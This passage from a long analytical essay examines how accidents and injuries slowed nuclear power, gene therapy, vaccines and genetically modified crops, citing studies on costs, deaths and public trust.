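American utilities ordered only two reactors in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and they eventually cancelled nearly all those they had ordered after 1973. The 1973 oil crisis slowed the growth in demand for electricity, so utilities needed fewer new power stations of any kind. High interest rates were especially bad for nuclear plants, which cost a lot to build and little to fuel. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which American plants begun after 1970 overran their construction budgets by an average of 241%, not counting interest.

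An accident can still make such problems worse. Suppose a utility borrows $4 billion at 10% interest, finishes its plant, then waits two years while engineers refit the cooling system to satisfy a new rule. The interest alone adds $840 million. The rule might cost far less if it were issued before construction began. Makarin and colleagues note that regulators often changed requirements during construction, and that builders have abandoned 90 reactors worldwide since the 1980s, including 40 in the United States.

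Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure how much of the increase came from regulation. They first checked whether plants became cheaper to build when a design was repeated, as the industry had expected. Across 107 American plants, the cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total capacity doubled. It also rose within each of the four standard designs that utilities built most, and the first plant was the cheapest in three of them.

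They then split the cost of one standard design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. A 1988 government database listed causes of this growth, including the rapid growth of safety rules, work that crews had to redo when designs changed, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale.

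The most detailed part of the study covers the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The researchers attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with on-site work. The rest came from redesign and from a fall in productivity that no rule had directly caused.

The 30% figure probably underestimates what safety cost. The newer containment uses a steel shell five times as thick, partly so that natural air flow can cool the reactor in an emergency, and the researchers counted that change as research and development. But safety cannot explain the whole rise in costs. Workers surveyed at six plants blamed 27% of their unproductive time on missing tools and materials. The containment also accounts for only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, so its cost breakdown may not apply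 to the rest of the plant.

The timing suggests that Three Mile Island mattered. Nuclear crews installed much less steel and concrete per hour in 1980 than in 1979. Over the whole period, productivity fell five or six times as fast in nuclear construction as in the construction industry generally. Costs had already been rising, so the accident seems to have worsened an existing problem, and the stricter rules then made a revival harder.

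Other countries heard about the same accidents, but their reactor costs followed different paths. Makarin and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus to support the view that licensing, regulatory delays and compulsory refits contributed significantly to rising construction costs. But Eash-Gates and colleagues report that costs in Japan were stable from 1980 to 2011, and that French costs fell when the same firm built the same model repeatedly. France raised the nuclear share of its electricity from 8.5% to over 70% between 1977 and 1987, a period that included the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Fear of an accident evidently need not make reactors unaffordable. Much depends on whether the builder can repeat a design and whether the government keeps the rules steady.

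### Chernobyl as a natural experiment

Makarin and colleagues used Chernobyl as a natural experiment to test whether an accident can slow the growth of nuclear power in other countries. Nobody in the United States or Britain caused the accident, so a sudden change there afterwards might be its effect. The researchers compared the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant.

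In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year, depending on the statistical controls. In the other 19, it fell by about 0.3 at most, and without controls it did not fall at all.

The comparison has a serious problem because reactors take years to build. If a reactor did not open in 1987, the reason was usually that nobody had ordered it in the 1970s. An immediate drop in 1986 can therefore reflect Chernobyl only if the accident delayed or stopped plants already under construction. An earlier abstract of this research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. For the United States, however, the fall in orders is a simpler explanation. Oil prices also collapsed in early 1986, which made fossil fuels more attractive everywhere at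 once.

The evidence from within countries is more informative because the politicians being compared heard the same news. The researchers examined about 37,000 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members voted against nuclear power more often when they had received more money from fossil fuel companies. The change was concentrated in close votes. In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament, and these members began to give many more anti-nuclear speeches than their colleagues. They did not speak more about hospitals, health or clean water, so a general concern for public safety probably does not explain the difference. Of the anti-nuclear speeches in the sample, 43% mentioned coal and only 10% mentioned Chernobyl.

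American newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it. Companies, unions and newspapers can all amplify the perceived risk of a technology, and some of them had money or jobs at stake. The evidence that fossil fuel companies increased their political donations is less convincing. The estimated rise was about 40% in the 1986 election cycle, but it was only marginally statistically significant and did not appear among the firms that donated.

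The public's fear could still have been genuine. Lobbyists had campaigned against nuclear power since the 1950s, and the results suggest that fear made legislators more willing to listen to them. A company that wants to slow down a competitor's technology can use distrust that an accident has already caused.

The slowdown may also have made nuclear power less safe, because democracies kept old reactors running instead of building new ones. The slowdown after Chernobyl raised the average age of their reactors by 3.75 years relative to reactors in other countries. Makarin and colleagues estimate from past incidents that accidents become more likely as reactors age, and that older designs are riskier at any age. Opposing new reactors for fear of a meltdown could therefore leave people living near older, more dangerous ones.

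### Deaths from the fuels that replaced nuclear power

The main harm from having less nuclear power depends on what replaces it. Kharecha and Hansen used European estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity, which is a billion kilowatt-hours. The averages were 28.67 deaths for coal, 2.82 for natural gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. A large, 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time generates about 7.9 TWh a year. By these estimates, replacing it with coal would cause about 225 extra deaths a year, and replacing it with gas would cause about 22.

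From these rates, Kharecha and Hansen calculated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They estimated that it caused 4,900. The death rates for coal and gas could be four times lower or higher, so the number of deaths prevented could be anywhere from roughly 460,000 to 7.4 million. The researchers also assumed that coal would have replaced about 95% of the nuclear electricity. If gas had replaced all of it, the number of deaths prevented would fall to about a tenth. The estimate covers only reactors that operated, so it does not directly measure the harm from not building more.

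Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013) criticised the estimate in *Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions"*. They argued that renewable energy and greater efficiency cut emissions better than nuclear power does, and that Kharecha and Hansen had used too low a death toll for Chernobyl and neglected other costs. Kharecha and Hansen's *Response to Comment* (2013) concedes that the analysis mostly left out evacuations and property damage, but replies that wind and solar power vary with the weather and could not replace plants that run continuously. That reply is fairly strong for the past, because renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2% of the world's electricity in 2000–2009, but weaker for new plants, which now compete with much cheaper solar panels and batteries.

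Germany offers a more direct test, because reactors that could have kept running closed early. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data to predict how much each German power plant would have generated with and without the closures. The result was about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, as World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports. Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives average yearly figures for the two cases:

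| Source of electricity | With the phase-out (TWh) | Without it (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |
| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 | −10.2 |

Hard coal replaced just over half of the lost nuclear power and accounted for about four-fifths of the extra deaths. The 2020 working paper put the total cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths. In the version published in 2022, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha give a lower range of €3–8 billion, again mostly from deaths. They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

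The zero in the table is the most questionable assumption. Germany was expanding wind and solar power rapidly in those years, as part of the same energy policy. If closing reactors helped to win political support for renewables, Germany would have had less wind and solar power without the phase-out, and would have burned more coal than the model predicts. The model also compares the phase-out with a case in which the reactors stay open. Many of them would have closed before 2022 anyway under the phase-out agreed around 2000, so only some of the deaths are due to the reaction to Fukushima.

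In Japan, Neidell and colleagues found additional deaths from cold. Expensive imported fuel raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating, and people used less of it. The researchers compared cities in regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power, where prices rose more, with cities in regions that had not. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in very cold weather between 2011 and 2014, in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was similar, the national total would be about 4,600.

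That is more than the 1,232 evacuation deaths, and the 2019 paper concludes that stopping the reactors probably killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but omits this comparison. Large cities may not represent the whole country, and world oil prices peaked in 2012, which made the replacement fuel unusually expensive. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths by helping poor households pay for heating. The estimate leaves out both deaths from the additional air pollution and any accident that the shutdown may have prevented. After the tsunami, nobody knew how well the other reactors would withstand another one.

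The evacuation deaths resulted from an attempt to protect people from radiation, and the cold deaths from an attempt to protect them from a second accident. On these figures, both precautions killed many more people than the radiation did, although the radiation might have killed more without the evacuation.

Makarin and colleagues give by far the largest estimate, 318 million years of life lost worldwide because of the slowdown after Chernobyl. Using satellite data from after 2000, they found that air pollution in nearby cities fell when a nuclear plant opened, which they estimated saved about 816,000 years of life per plant. They multiplied this by the 389 plants they calculated were missing because of the slowdown. They warn, with good reason, against taking the result literally. The calculation assumes that the effect of Chernobyl continued at full strength for 38 years. It also appears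 to count missing reactors but credit each with the benefit of a whole plant, although many plants have several reactors. The American share, 141 million years, depends on 173 missing reactors, but American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl.

The estimates for Germany and Japan are much more reliable, because they concern reactors that existed and could have run. They support a fairly firm conclusion that closing a working reactor early causes deaths if coal replaces it or if people can no longer afford to heat their homes. The number of lives lost worldwide because utilities did not build new reactors is much less certain, since much of the decline in construction had other causes.

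### The recovery in support

Public opposition has not been permanent. Makarin and colleagues cite Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who favoured nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016. They attribute this to Fukushima, but most of the fall came more than a year after the accident. Gallup found 57% in favour both just before it and a year later. By March 2025 the share had risen back to 61%. The high figure in 2010, 24 years after Chernobyl, also suggests that opposition fades.

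Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in April 2023, although public support for the phase-out had fallen. In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, more than 81% of residents supported the phase-out. By the time the reactors closed, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas scarce and expensive, and 59% of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the closure was wrong. The owners had spent years preparing to shut the reactors and could not quickly have obtained the staff and fuel needed to keep them running.

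Other governments have changed course. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law to phase out nuclear power. That month, President Trump ordered the NRC to make licensing decisions faster and set a target of ten large American reactors under construction by 2030. Even Three Mile Island may produce electricity again. Its undamaged reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money, but in 2024 its owner announced plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres.

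Building new reactors will take longer than winning back support for them. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, among the first that American companies had started in decades, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. By 2020 their estimated cost had already risen from $14 billion to $25 billion. Crews there and at an abandoned project in South Carolina had installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed. Eash-Gates and colleagues list gaps in skills and training among the likely reasons, and an industry that has built almost no reactors for a generation will have few experienced workers.

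The new support may also have little to do with trust. Pollsters usually ask whether people favour nuclear power, and someone worried about climate change or electricity bills can favour it while trusting its operators no more than before. Such support could disappear quickly after another accident, or if electricity became cheap again.

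## Gene therapy and vaccines: trials and products halted after injuries

Distrust slowed nuclear power over decades, through stricter rules, rising costs and cancelled orders. In medicine, a regulator can halt a trial or a manufacturer can stop shipments within days of an injury, and investors and volunteers may then leave. The resulting delays are also easier to study, because the victims are known and doctors can often work out what hurt them. Some treatments have come back within weeks, but Americans have had no vaccine against Lyme disease for 24 years.

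### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats a disease by delivering a working gene to the patient's cells. The carrier, called a vector, is usually a virus that researchers have altered so it cannot multiply. In 1999 the University of Pennsylvania was testing a vector for ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. Babies with the complete form usually die. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona who joined the trial, had a partial form that diet and drugs largely controlled. The trial was designed to find a safe dose, so he could not expect to benefit. His father later said Jesse wanted to help doctors save sick babies.

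On 13 September 1999 Gelsinger received the highest dose in the trial, about 38 trillion virus particles, through a catheter into the artery that supplies the liver. The 17 volunteers before him had had fevers, aches and abnormal blood test results, but nothing life-threatening. About 18 hours later Gelsinger was jaundiced and confused. His immune system had reacted severely to the virus, his organs failed, and he died on 17 September. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes his death as the first directly attributed to gene transfer.

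The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2002) found that the researchers had broken their own safety rules, and listed the violations in a notice to James Wilson, who directed the gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial. The protocol required the team to halt the trial if a single volunteer had a serious toxic reaction. One volunteer had such a reaction in June 1998 and others did later, but the team continued. In August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, Wilson told the university's review board that "all participants have remained well". He had also agreed with the FDA that each dose group would include only one man, who would be treated third, because men with the disorder may be more fragile. Gelsinger was the second person to receive the highest dose. According to Steinbrook, Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly on the day of his infusion for him to be eligible.

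A halt in 1998 might not have saved him, because the trial would probably have resumed. The FDA knew of at least one of the earlier reactions and responded by requiring an extra volunteer at that dose.

The consent form warned that the virus could inflame the liver and even threaten life, but it left out the serious reactions in earlier volunteers and the deaths of monkeys that had received the vector. Those monkeys had received more than 15 times Gelsinger's dose relative to body weight, and monkeys on his dose had only minor liver damage. The omission deprived him of information he might have wanted, but given the difference in dose, it does not show that anyone foresaw his death.

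Wilson also had a financial interest in the results. He had helped to found Genovo, a company with the right to sell his discoveries, and he and his family owned 30% of it. Genovo gave his institute more than $4 million a year. A university committee reviewed the arrangement in 1995, and a draft of its minutes included the question of how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version did not. The consent form disclosed the financial interest in one sentence, without amounts. Less than a year after Gelsinger's death, another company agreed to buy Genovo with shares, and Wilson's portion was then worth about $13.5 million. He denied that money had influenced any clinical decision, and the safety violations are just as serious whether or not it did.

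For nearly three months after his son's death, Gelsinger's father, Paul, defended the doctors. He changed his mind in December 1999, at a public meeting of a committee that advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH). There he learned that the treatment had never worked in any human, although his conversations with one of the researchers had led him to believe that it was working. He concluded that the researchers had misled him. In Slovic's survey, people likewise lost much more trust in nuclear managers over falsified records than over an accident that staff brought under control.

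In January 2000 the FDA closed every trial at the institute, and the university shut the institute in 2002. The government also accused the researchers and two institutions of making false statements. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005) reports that, under the settlement, the university paid $517,496, a children's hospital paid $514,622, and Wilson agreed not to sponsor a clinical trial for five years. None of them admitted wrongdoing.

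Problems also occurred outside Pennsylvania. After Gelsinger's death, the FDA and NIH reminded other gene therapy researchers that they had to report serious harm to volunteers, and the NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, some about earlier deaths. A trial at one medical centre had stopped in June 1999 after three of its first six participants, all terminally ill with cancer, died. Anyone who suspected in late 1999 that gene therapy researchers were not reporting harm properly was right. The government increased inspections and opened a public database of trials in 2004, much as Congress had tightened drug law in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster.

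### Leukaemia in the immune deficiency trials

The next harm came from an effective treatment for X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1), often called "bubble boy disease". Children with SCID-X1 have almost no immune defences and usually die young without a bone marrow transplant. Researchers in France removed bone marrow cells from children with the disease, used a retrovirus to insert the missing gene, and returned the cells. Many of the children developed working immune systems.

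In August 2002, a patient in a gene therapy trial for SCID-X1 developed a leukaemia-like illness, and the FDA learned of a second case in January 2003. According to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, the agency then halted all American trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells, and eased the ban in April. *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine* reports that five of the 20 patients in the SCID-X1 trials eventually developed leukaemia. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, one of the five died, and a sixth case appeared about fifteen years later.

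Researchers traced the cause to the retrovirus, which inserts its gene into the patient's chromosomes at a place they could not control. In these children, the inserted gene had landed near *LMO2*, a gene that can make cells multiply without limit, and had switched it on. Researchers needed a vector less likely to activate neighbouring genes, which took years to develop. *20 Years of Legislation* dates the arrival of safer vectors to 2007 and lists later successes in treating haemophilia, sickle cell disease, inherited blindness and blood cancers.

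### Distrust and immature vectors

European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012. In December 2017 the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, Luxturna, which treats a rare form of blindness. That was 18 years after Gelsinger's death, but distrust caused only part of the delay.

Distrust clearly caused some of the slowdown in gene therapy. Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures* reports that in the mid-2000s Richard Jude Samulski, a pioneer of the field, told people he worked on "biological nanoparticles" because he thought researchers needed a disguise. It also describes a team, working on an inherited immune deficiency, that could enrol only one patient at a time. Wilson's research funding dried up, according to Gulf Times' *Doctor whose drug killed teen returns*.

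Researchers evidently kept starting gene therapy trials after the injuries, although *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* describes the harms as basically halting development. The NIH had registered 372 gene therapy trials by February 2000. Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, counted 2,335 worldwide between 1989 and 2015. The two counts cover different areas, and the yearly numbers did not rise steadily.

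The vectors of 1999 were also not good enough. *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* reports that Pennsylvania's vector reached only about 1% of liver cells in patients, although the same approach had restored 80–90% of normal enzyme activity in mice. Even if Gelsinger had lived, the treatment would not have worked. In 1995, an NIH review had warned of significant problems in every basic part of the field. Wilson told Scientific American that Gelsinger's death triggered a fall from favour that was coming anyway. He has an obvious reason to think so, but the leukaemia cases support his view, because they would have happened whatever his team had done.

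Luxturna's history gives a rough upper limit on the delay. The therapy uses a different virus, adeno-associated virus (AAV). In 2001, Jean Bennett, who also worked at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues used AAV to restore some sight to blind dogs. Her team treated its first patients in 2007, and approval followed ten years later, which is a normal time for a new medicine. Unless distrust also slowed the trials, it could account for at most the six or so years between the dogs and the patients. Any careful team would have needed part of that time for safety tests and manufacturing, so a delay of a few years seems more plausible for Luxturna than one of 18.

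The halt may have helped later treatments. Wilson could no longer run human trials, so he concentrated on finding better vectors. His laboratory discovered several new types of AAV, one of which carries the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019.

### Elevidys

Three deaths in 2025 tested whether regulators, investors and patients now respond differently. Elevidys is a gene therapy from the American company Sarepta for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys and usually kills them by early adulthood. In March and June, Sarepta reported that two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving it. In July, the public learned that a man had died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which used the same vector for a different muscle disease. Sarepta had not mentioned his death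 on a call with investors that week.

The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys on 18 July. The company refused at first, then agreed three days later. On 28 July the FDA said shipments could resume for patients who could still walk. In November it limited the approval to those patients and added its most serious type of warning, about liver injury.

This response was much faster and more precise than the one to Gelsinger's death. Within days the FDA had distinguished the group of patients in which the deaths had occurred from those for whom it still thought the treatment worthwhile. It also kept approving other companies' gene therapies, including one in September 2026 for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, a fatal childhood brain disease (FDA, 2026).

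Sarepta's shares fell 42% after one of the deaths, according to *Gene Therapy Has Lost Support on Wall Street* in Barron's. But the same article also describes commercial reasons for leaving the field. Pfizer, for example, had withdrawn a haemophilia gene therapy less than a year after its launch because few patients took it. *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reports that Elevidys was still losing sales and facing new competition a year after the deaths. Some of the decline in sales may be reasonable, since Elevidys had missed the main goal of its largest trial before the deaths, and the FDA had ruled out a whole group of patients.

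The comparison with 1999 is limited because Gelsinger died in an early trial of a treatment that had never worked in anyone, whereas by 2025 doctors had treated hundreds of boys with Elevidys. Many families of boys with Duchenne had few other options and wanted it to remain available. The FDA faced pressure both to restrict the treatment and to keep it available, and the official in charge of gene therapies left the agency the day after it allowed shipments to resume, although he soon returned. The quick recovery may reflect what patients stood to lose as much as any increase in trust.

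### Three vaccine withdrawals

Most people who receive a vaccine are healthy, so the public tolerates less risk from vaccines than from treatments for fatal diseases. Even so, the time taken to recover from a vaccine injury has varied from about a week to decades:

| Vaccine | Reported harm | Did the vaccine cause it? | Alternative at the time | Time without a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter's polio vaccine, 1955 | About 200 people paralysed and 10 dead | Yes | Other makers' polio vaccines | About a week, then a gradual return |
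| RotaShield, 1999 | Bowel blockage in about 1 in 10,000 infants | Yes | None | More than 6 years |
| LYMErix, 2002 | Arthritis | Studies found no link | None | 24 years so far |
| AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, 2021 | Rare blood clots, some fatal | Yes | Other Covid vaccines | None, since other vaccines remained in use |

Cutter Laboratories in California was one of the first makers of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which went on sale in April 1955. Salk's method used formaldehyde to kill the virus, but some of Cutter's batches still contained live virus. Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in vaccinated children, often starting in the injected arm. Federal epidemiologists traced most of the cases to Cutter, which recalled its vaccine on 27 April. The government suspended the national programme on 7 May, inspected each manufacturer, and began releasing vaccine again about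 a week later under stricter rules for filtering and testing.

Polio vaccination recovered despite injuries far worse than those in the other episodes. Annual polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957. Parents had good reason to accept the repaired vaccine because they had seen what polio did to children.

The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The FDA approved it in August 1998. In July 1999 federal health officials recommended suspending its use after 15 reports of intussusception, a condition in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it in October. The next American rotavirus vaccine, Merck's RotaTeq, was introduced in February 2006. Merck had tested it in about 70,000 infants, because a smaller trial could easily have missed a risk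 of 1 in 10,000.

Withdrawing RotaShield was a defensible choice for the United States. Rotavirus killed perhaps 20 to 60 American children a year, while vaccinating all four million babies born each year would have caused about 400 bowel blockages. Most would have been treatable, but they would have occurred in healthy infants. The balance was very different in poor countries, which had nearly all of the roughly 440,000 child deaths from rotavirus worldwide each year. If RotaShield had reached a tenth of the world's infants, about 13 million a year, and halved their risk of dying from the virus, it would have prevented about 22,000 deaths a year and caused about 1,300 bowel blockages. Even if every blockage had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved far more children than it killed.

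Health officials in poor countries found it hard to offer children a vaccine that Americans had rejected as unsafe, so the American decision affected countries where its reasoning did not apply. But RotaShield might not have reached many of those children anyway. The World Health Organization did not recommend the replacement vaccines for every country until 2009, and the poorest countries waited even longer.

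LYMErix was a vaccine against Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that can damage the joints, heart and nerves. After the FDA approved it in December 1998, some recipients reported arthritis. A link was plausible because one fragment of the bacterial protein in the vaccine resembled a human protein and might have led the immune system to attack the joints. Recipients sued, and newspapers and television reported their stories. The FDA looked for an increase in arthritis and found none, but sales collapsed. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, withdrew LYMErix in February 2002, citing poor demand.

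Demand was also poor for reasons other than distrust. LYMErix required three injections over a year, might have needed regular boosters, and was not available to children under 15. Official advisers had recommended it only weakly. Lyme disease usually responds to antibiotics, so people had less reason to accept even an imagined risk.

The successor to LYMErix, from Pfizer and the French company Valneva, was 73.2–74.8% effective in its main trial, according to Medical Daily's *The First Lyme Disease Vaccine in 24 Years* (2026). LYMErix had been about 76% effective after three doses. Valneva had replaced the fragment that people blamed for arthritis, although nobody had shown that it caused any. The new vaccine is suitable for children as young as five, but it would give adults in the United States roughly the protection they could buy in 1998, after almost a quarter of a century without a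 vaccine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the companies' application for review in August 2026, when there was still no approved human vaccine for Lyme disease, according to Everson's *Pfizer and Valneva’s application for Lyme disease vaccine candidate validated by EMA* (2026).

### The Covid vaccine pauses of 2021

In March 2021, doctors in Europe reported rare blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. Seventeen European Union countries had suspended it by 16 March, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the European Medicines Agency said the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of those countries resumed using it. The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine from 13 to 23 April for a similar reason. Critics warned that pauses during a pandemic would frighten people away from vaccination altogether, while supporters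 thought people would trust a safety system more if they saw it working.

People did lose confidence in both vaccines. *‘Erring on the side of rare events’?* cites polls in which 55% of Germans and 61% of French people considered AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe, and the share of Americans confident in Johnson & Johnson's fell from 52% to 37%.

Willingness to accept Covid vaccination in general changed much less. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 2,628 survey responses from Dutch people shortly before and after their country's suspension. General vaccination intentions did not change significantly, and trust in the government's campaign fell by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale. But respondents were 0.7 points less willing to take AstraZeneca's vaccine than Covid vaccines in general. In Italy,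 the suspension led people to switch to Pfizer's vaccine, especially in regions where people searched Google more for side effects, according to research cited in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*.

*Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) found a far larger effect, using a survey in and around Luxembourg that recorded the exact time of each answer. Willingness to be vaccinated fell sharply before the EMA's statement, then rose by almost 50 percentage points immediately after it. The statement and the return of the vaccine may well have reassured people, but the size of the increase is hard to believe. The estimate depends on about 130 volunteers who answered within days of the announcement, and the true effect could be anywhere from 21 to 83 points.

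Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, analysed answers from 56,193 unvaccinated adults before, during and after the American pause. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off, so the pause did not visibly speed up the rise. However, people left the group as they were vaccinated, which makes the trend a weaker guide to changes in opinion than it seems. If 60 of 100 unvaccinated people are willing and 20 of those get their injections, the hesitant share of the remainder rises from 40% to 50% without anyone changing their mind.

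Data on actual vaccinations avoid that problem. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 European countries that paused AstraZeneca's vaccine with nine that did not. After a pause, uptake of a first dose of any Covid vaccine was 0.52% lower and uptake of both doses was 1.49% lower, but either difference could easily have arisen by chance. People in the other nine countries had also heard about the clots, so the comparison measures the effect of the pause rather than of the news about clots. Doses were also scarce that spring, so when one person refused a dose, someone else could take it and the country's total would not change. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but with only 28 countries they could have missed a modest effect.

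The pauses evidently did not cause the collapse in vaccination that critics feared. Most people who distrusted AstraZeneca's vaccine could wait for another one, but where they could not, distrust could prevent vaccination altogether. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which depended on donated AstraZeneca doses, delayed its campaign in March 2021 because of the European suspensions. It later gave back about 1.3 million of its 1.7 million doses because it could not use them before they expired.

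### Why some recoveries are faster

Finding the cause of an injury limits suspicion of other products. Once epidemiologists had traced the polio cases to Cutter, parents had less reason to fear vaccine from the other manufacturers. Nobody knew how RotaShield caused bowel blockages, so people had reason to suspect any new rotavirus vaccine until a very large trial had cleared it.

Knowing the cause of an injury is not enough if nobody can yet fix it. Researchers understood the leukaemia cases fairly quickly, and the FDA eased its ban within three months, but developing a better vector took several years. Cutter had failed to kill the virus in its vaccine, a fault inspectors could address with filters and tests. The public could also see this being done, because the government had stopped the whole programme and then cleared each manufacturer in turn. With Elevidys, the FDA could exclude the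 group of patients in which the deaths had occurred, without waiting for a new vector.

An unproven harm can be harder for a company to recover from than a real one, because the company can at least repair a real fault it has found and announce the repair. Studies of LYMErix found no fault for GlaxoSmithKline to correct, but they could never rule out harm to a few unusually susceptible people.

When a product is halted, an alternative protects the public but often takes users from the original. Europeans who refused AstraZeneca's vaccine could take Pfizer's, and Americans could choose between two others when Johnson & Johnson's was unavailable. Neither paused vaccine regained its position. Johnson & Johnson's left the American market in 2023, and AstraZeneca withdrew its vaccine from the European Union in 2024, citing a surplus of newer vaccines.

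These explanations rest on only a handful of cases, and several of the advantages occurred together. The fault in Cutter's polio vaccine was known and could be repaired, substitutes were available, and polio terrified parents. LYMErix had none of these advantages. The cases therefore cannot show which advantage mattered most, and the severity of the disease may matter as much as anything a company or regulator does after an injury.

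## Genetically modified crops: rejection without a proven injury

LYMErix failed although studies found no link between the vaccine and the arthritis that some recipients had. People have rejected genetically modified (GM) crops more widely and for longer, although nobody has established that eating them has injured anyone. Scientists make GM crops by inserting genes, often from another species, into a plant's DNA in the laboratory. Most early GM crops had one of two traits. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller that the farmer sprays over the whole field. Insect-resistant crops, known as Bt crops, produce a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that kills certain caterpillars.

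American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and by 1999 more than half of the country's soybeans were GM. Over the same years, European shoppers, supermarkets and governments turned against GM crops.

### Why Europe and the United States diverged

GM food arrived in Europe at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in ten people. Officials had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister had offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. American GM soybeans reached European ports in the autumn of 1996, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary soybeans. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it gave Europeans a reason to doubt their governments' assurances about GM food, and Americans had no comparable reason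 to doubt the FDA.

Damaged trust can't be the whole explanation, because a GM food sold well in Britain for more than two years after the announcement. In February 1996 two supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than ordinary purée. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans, but sales fell from late 1998.

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on television that rats had grown poorly and developed weaker immune systems after eating GM potatoes. The potatoes, which were not sold in shops, carried a snowdrop gene for a protein that harms insects. The institute suspended Pusztai within days, stopped him from talking to journalists and did not renew his contract. In 1999 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded that his experiments were too poorly designed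 to show any harm. *The Lancet* published part of the work that October, although its reviewers disagreed about it.

The scientific criticism was reasonable, since Pusztai had tested only a few rats on each diet and the diets differed in more than the inserted gene. But silencing him probably did more damage than his interview, because it looked like a cover-up to the public.

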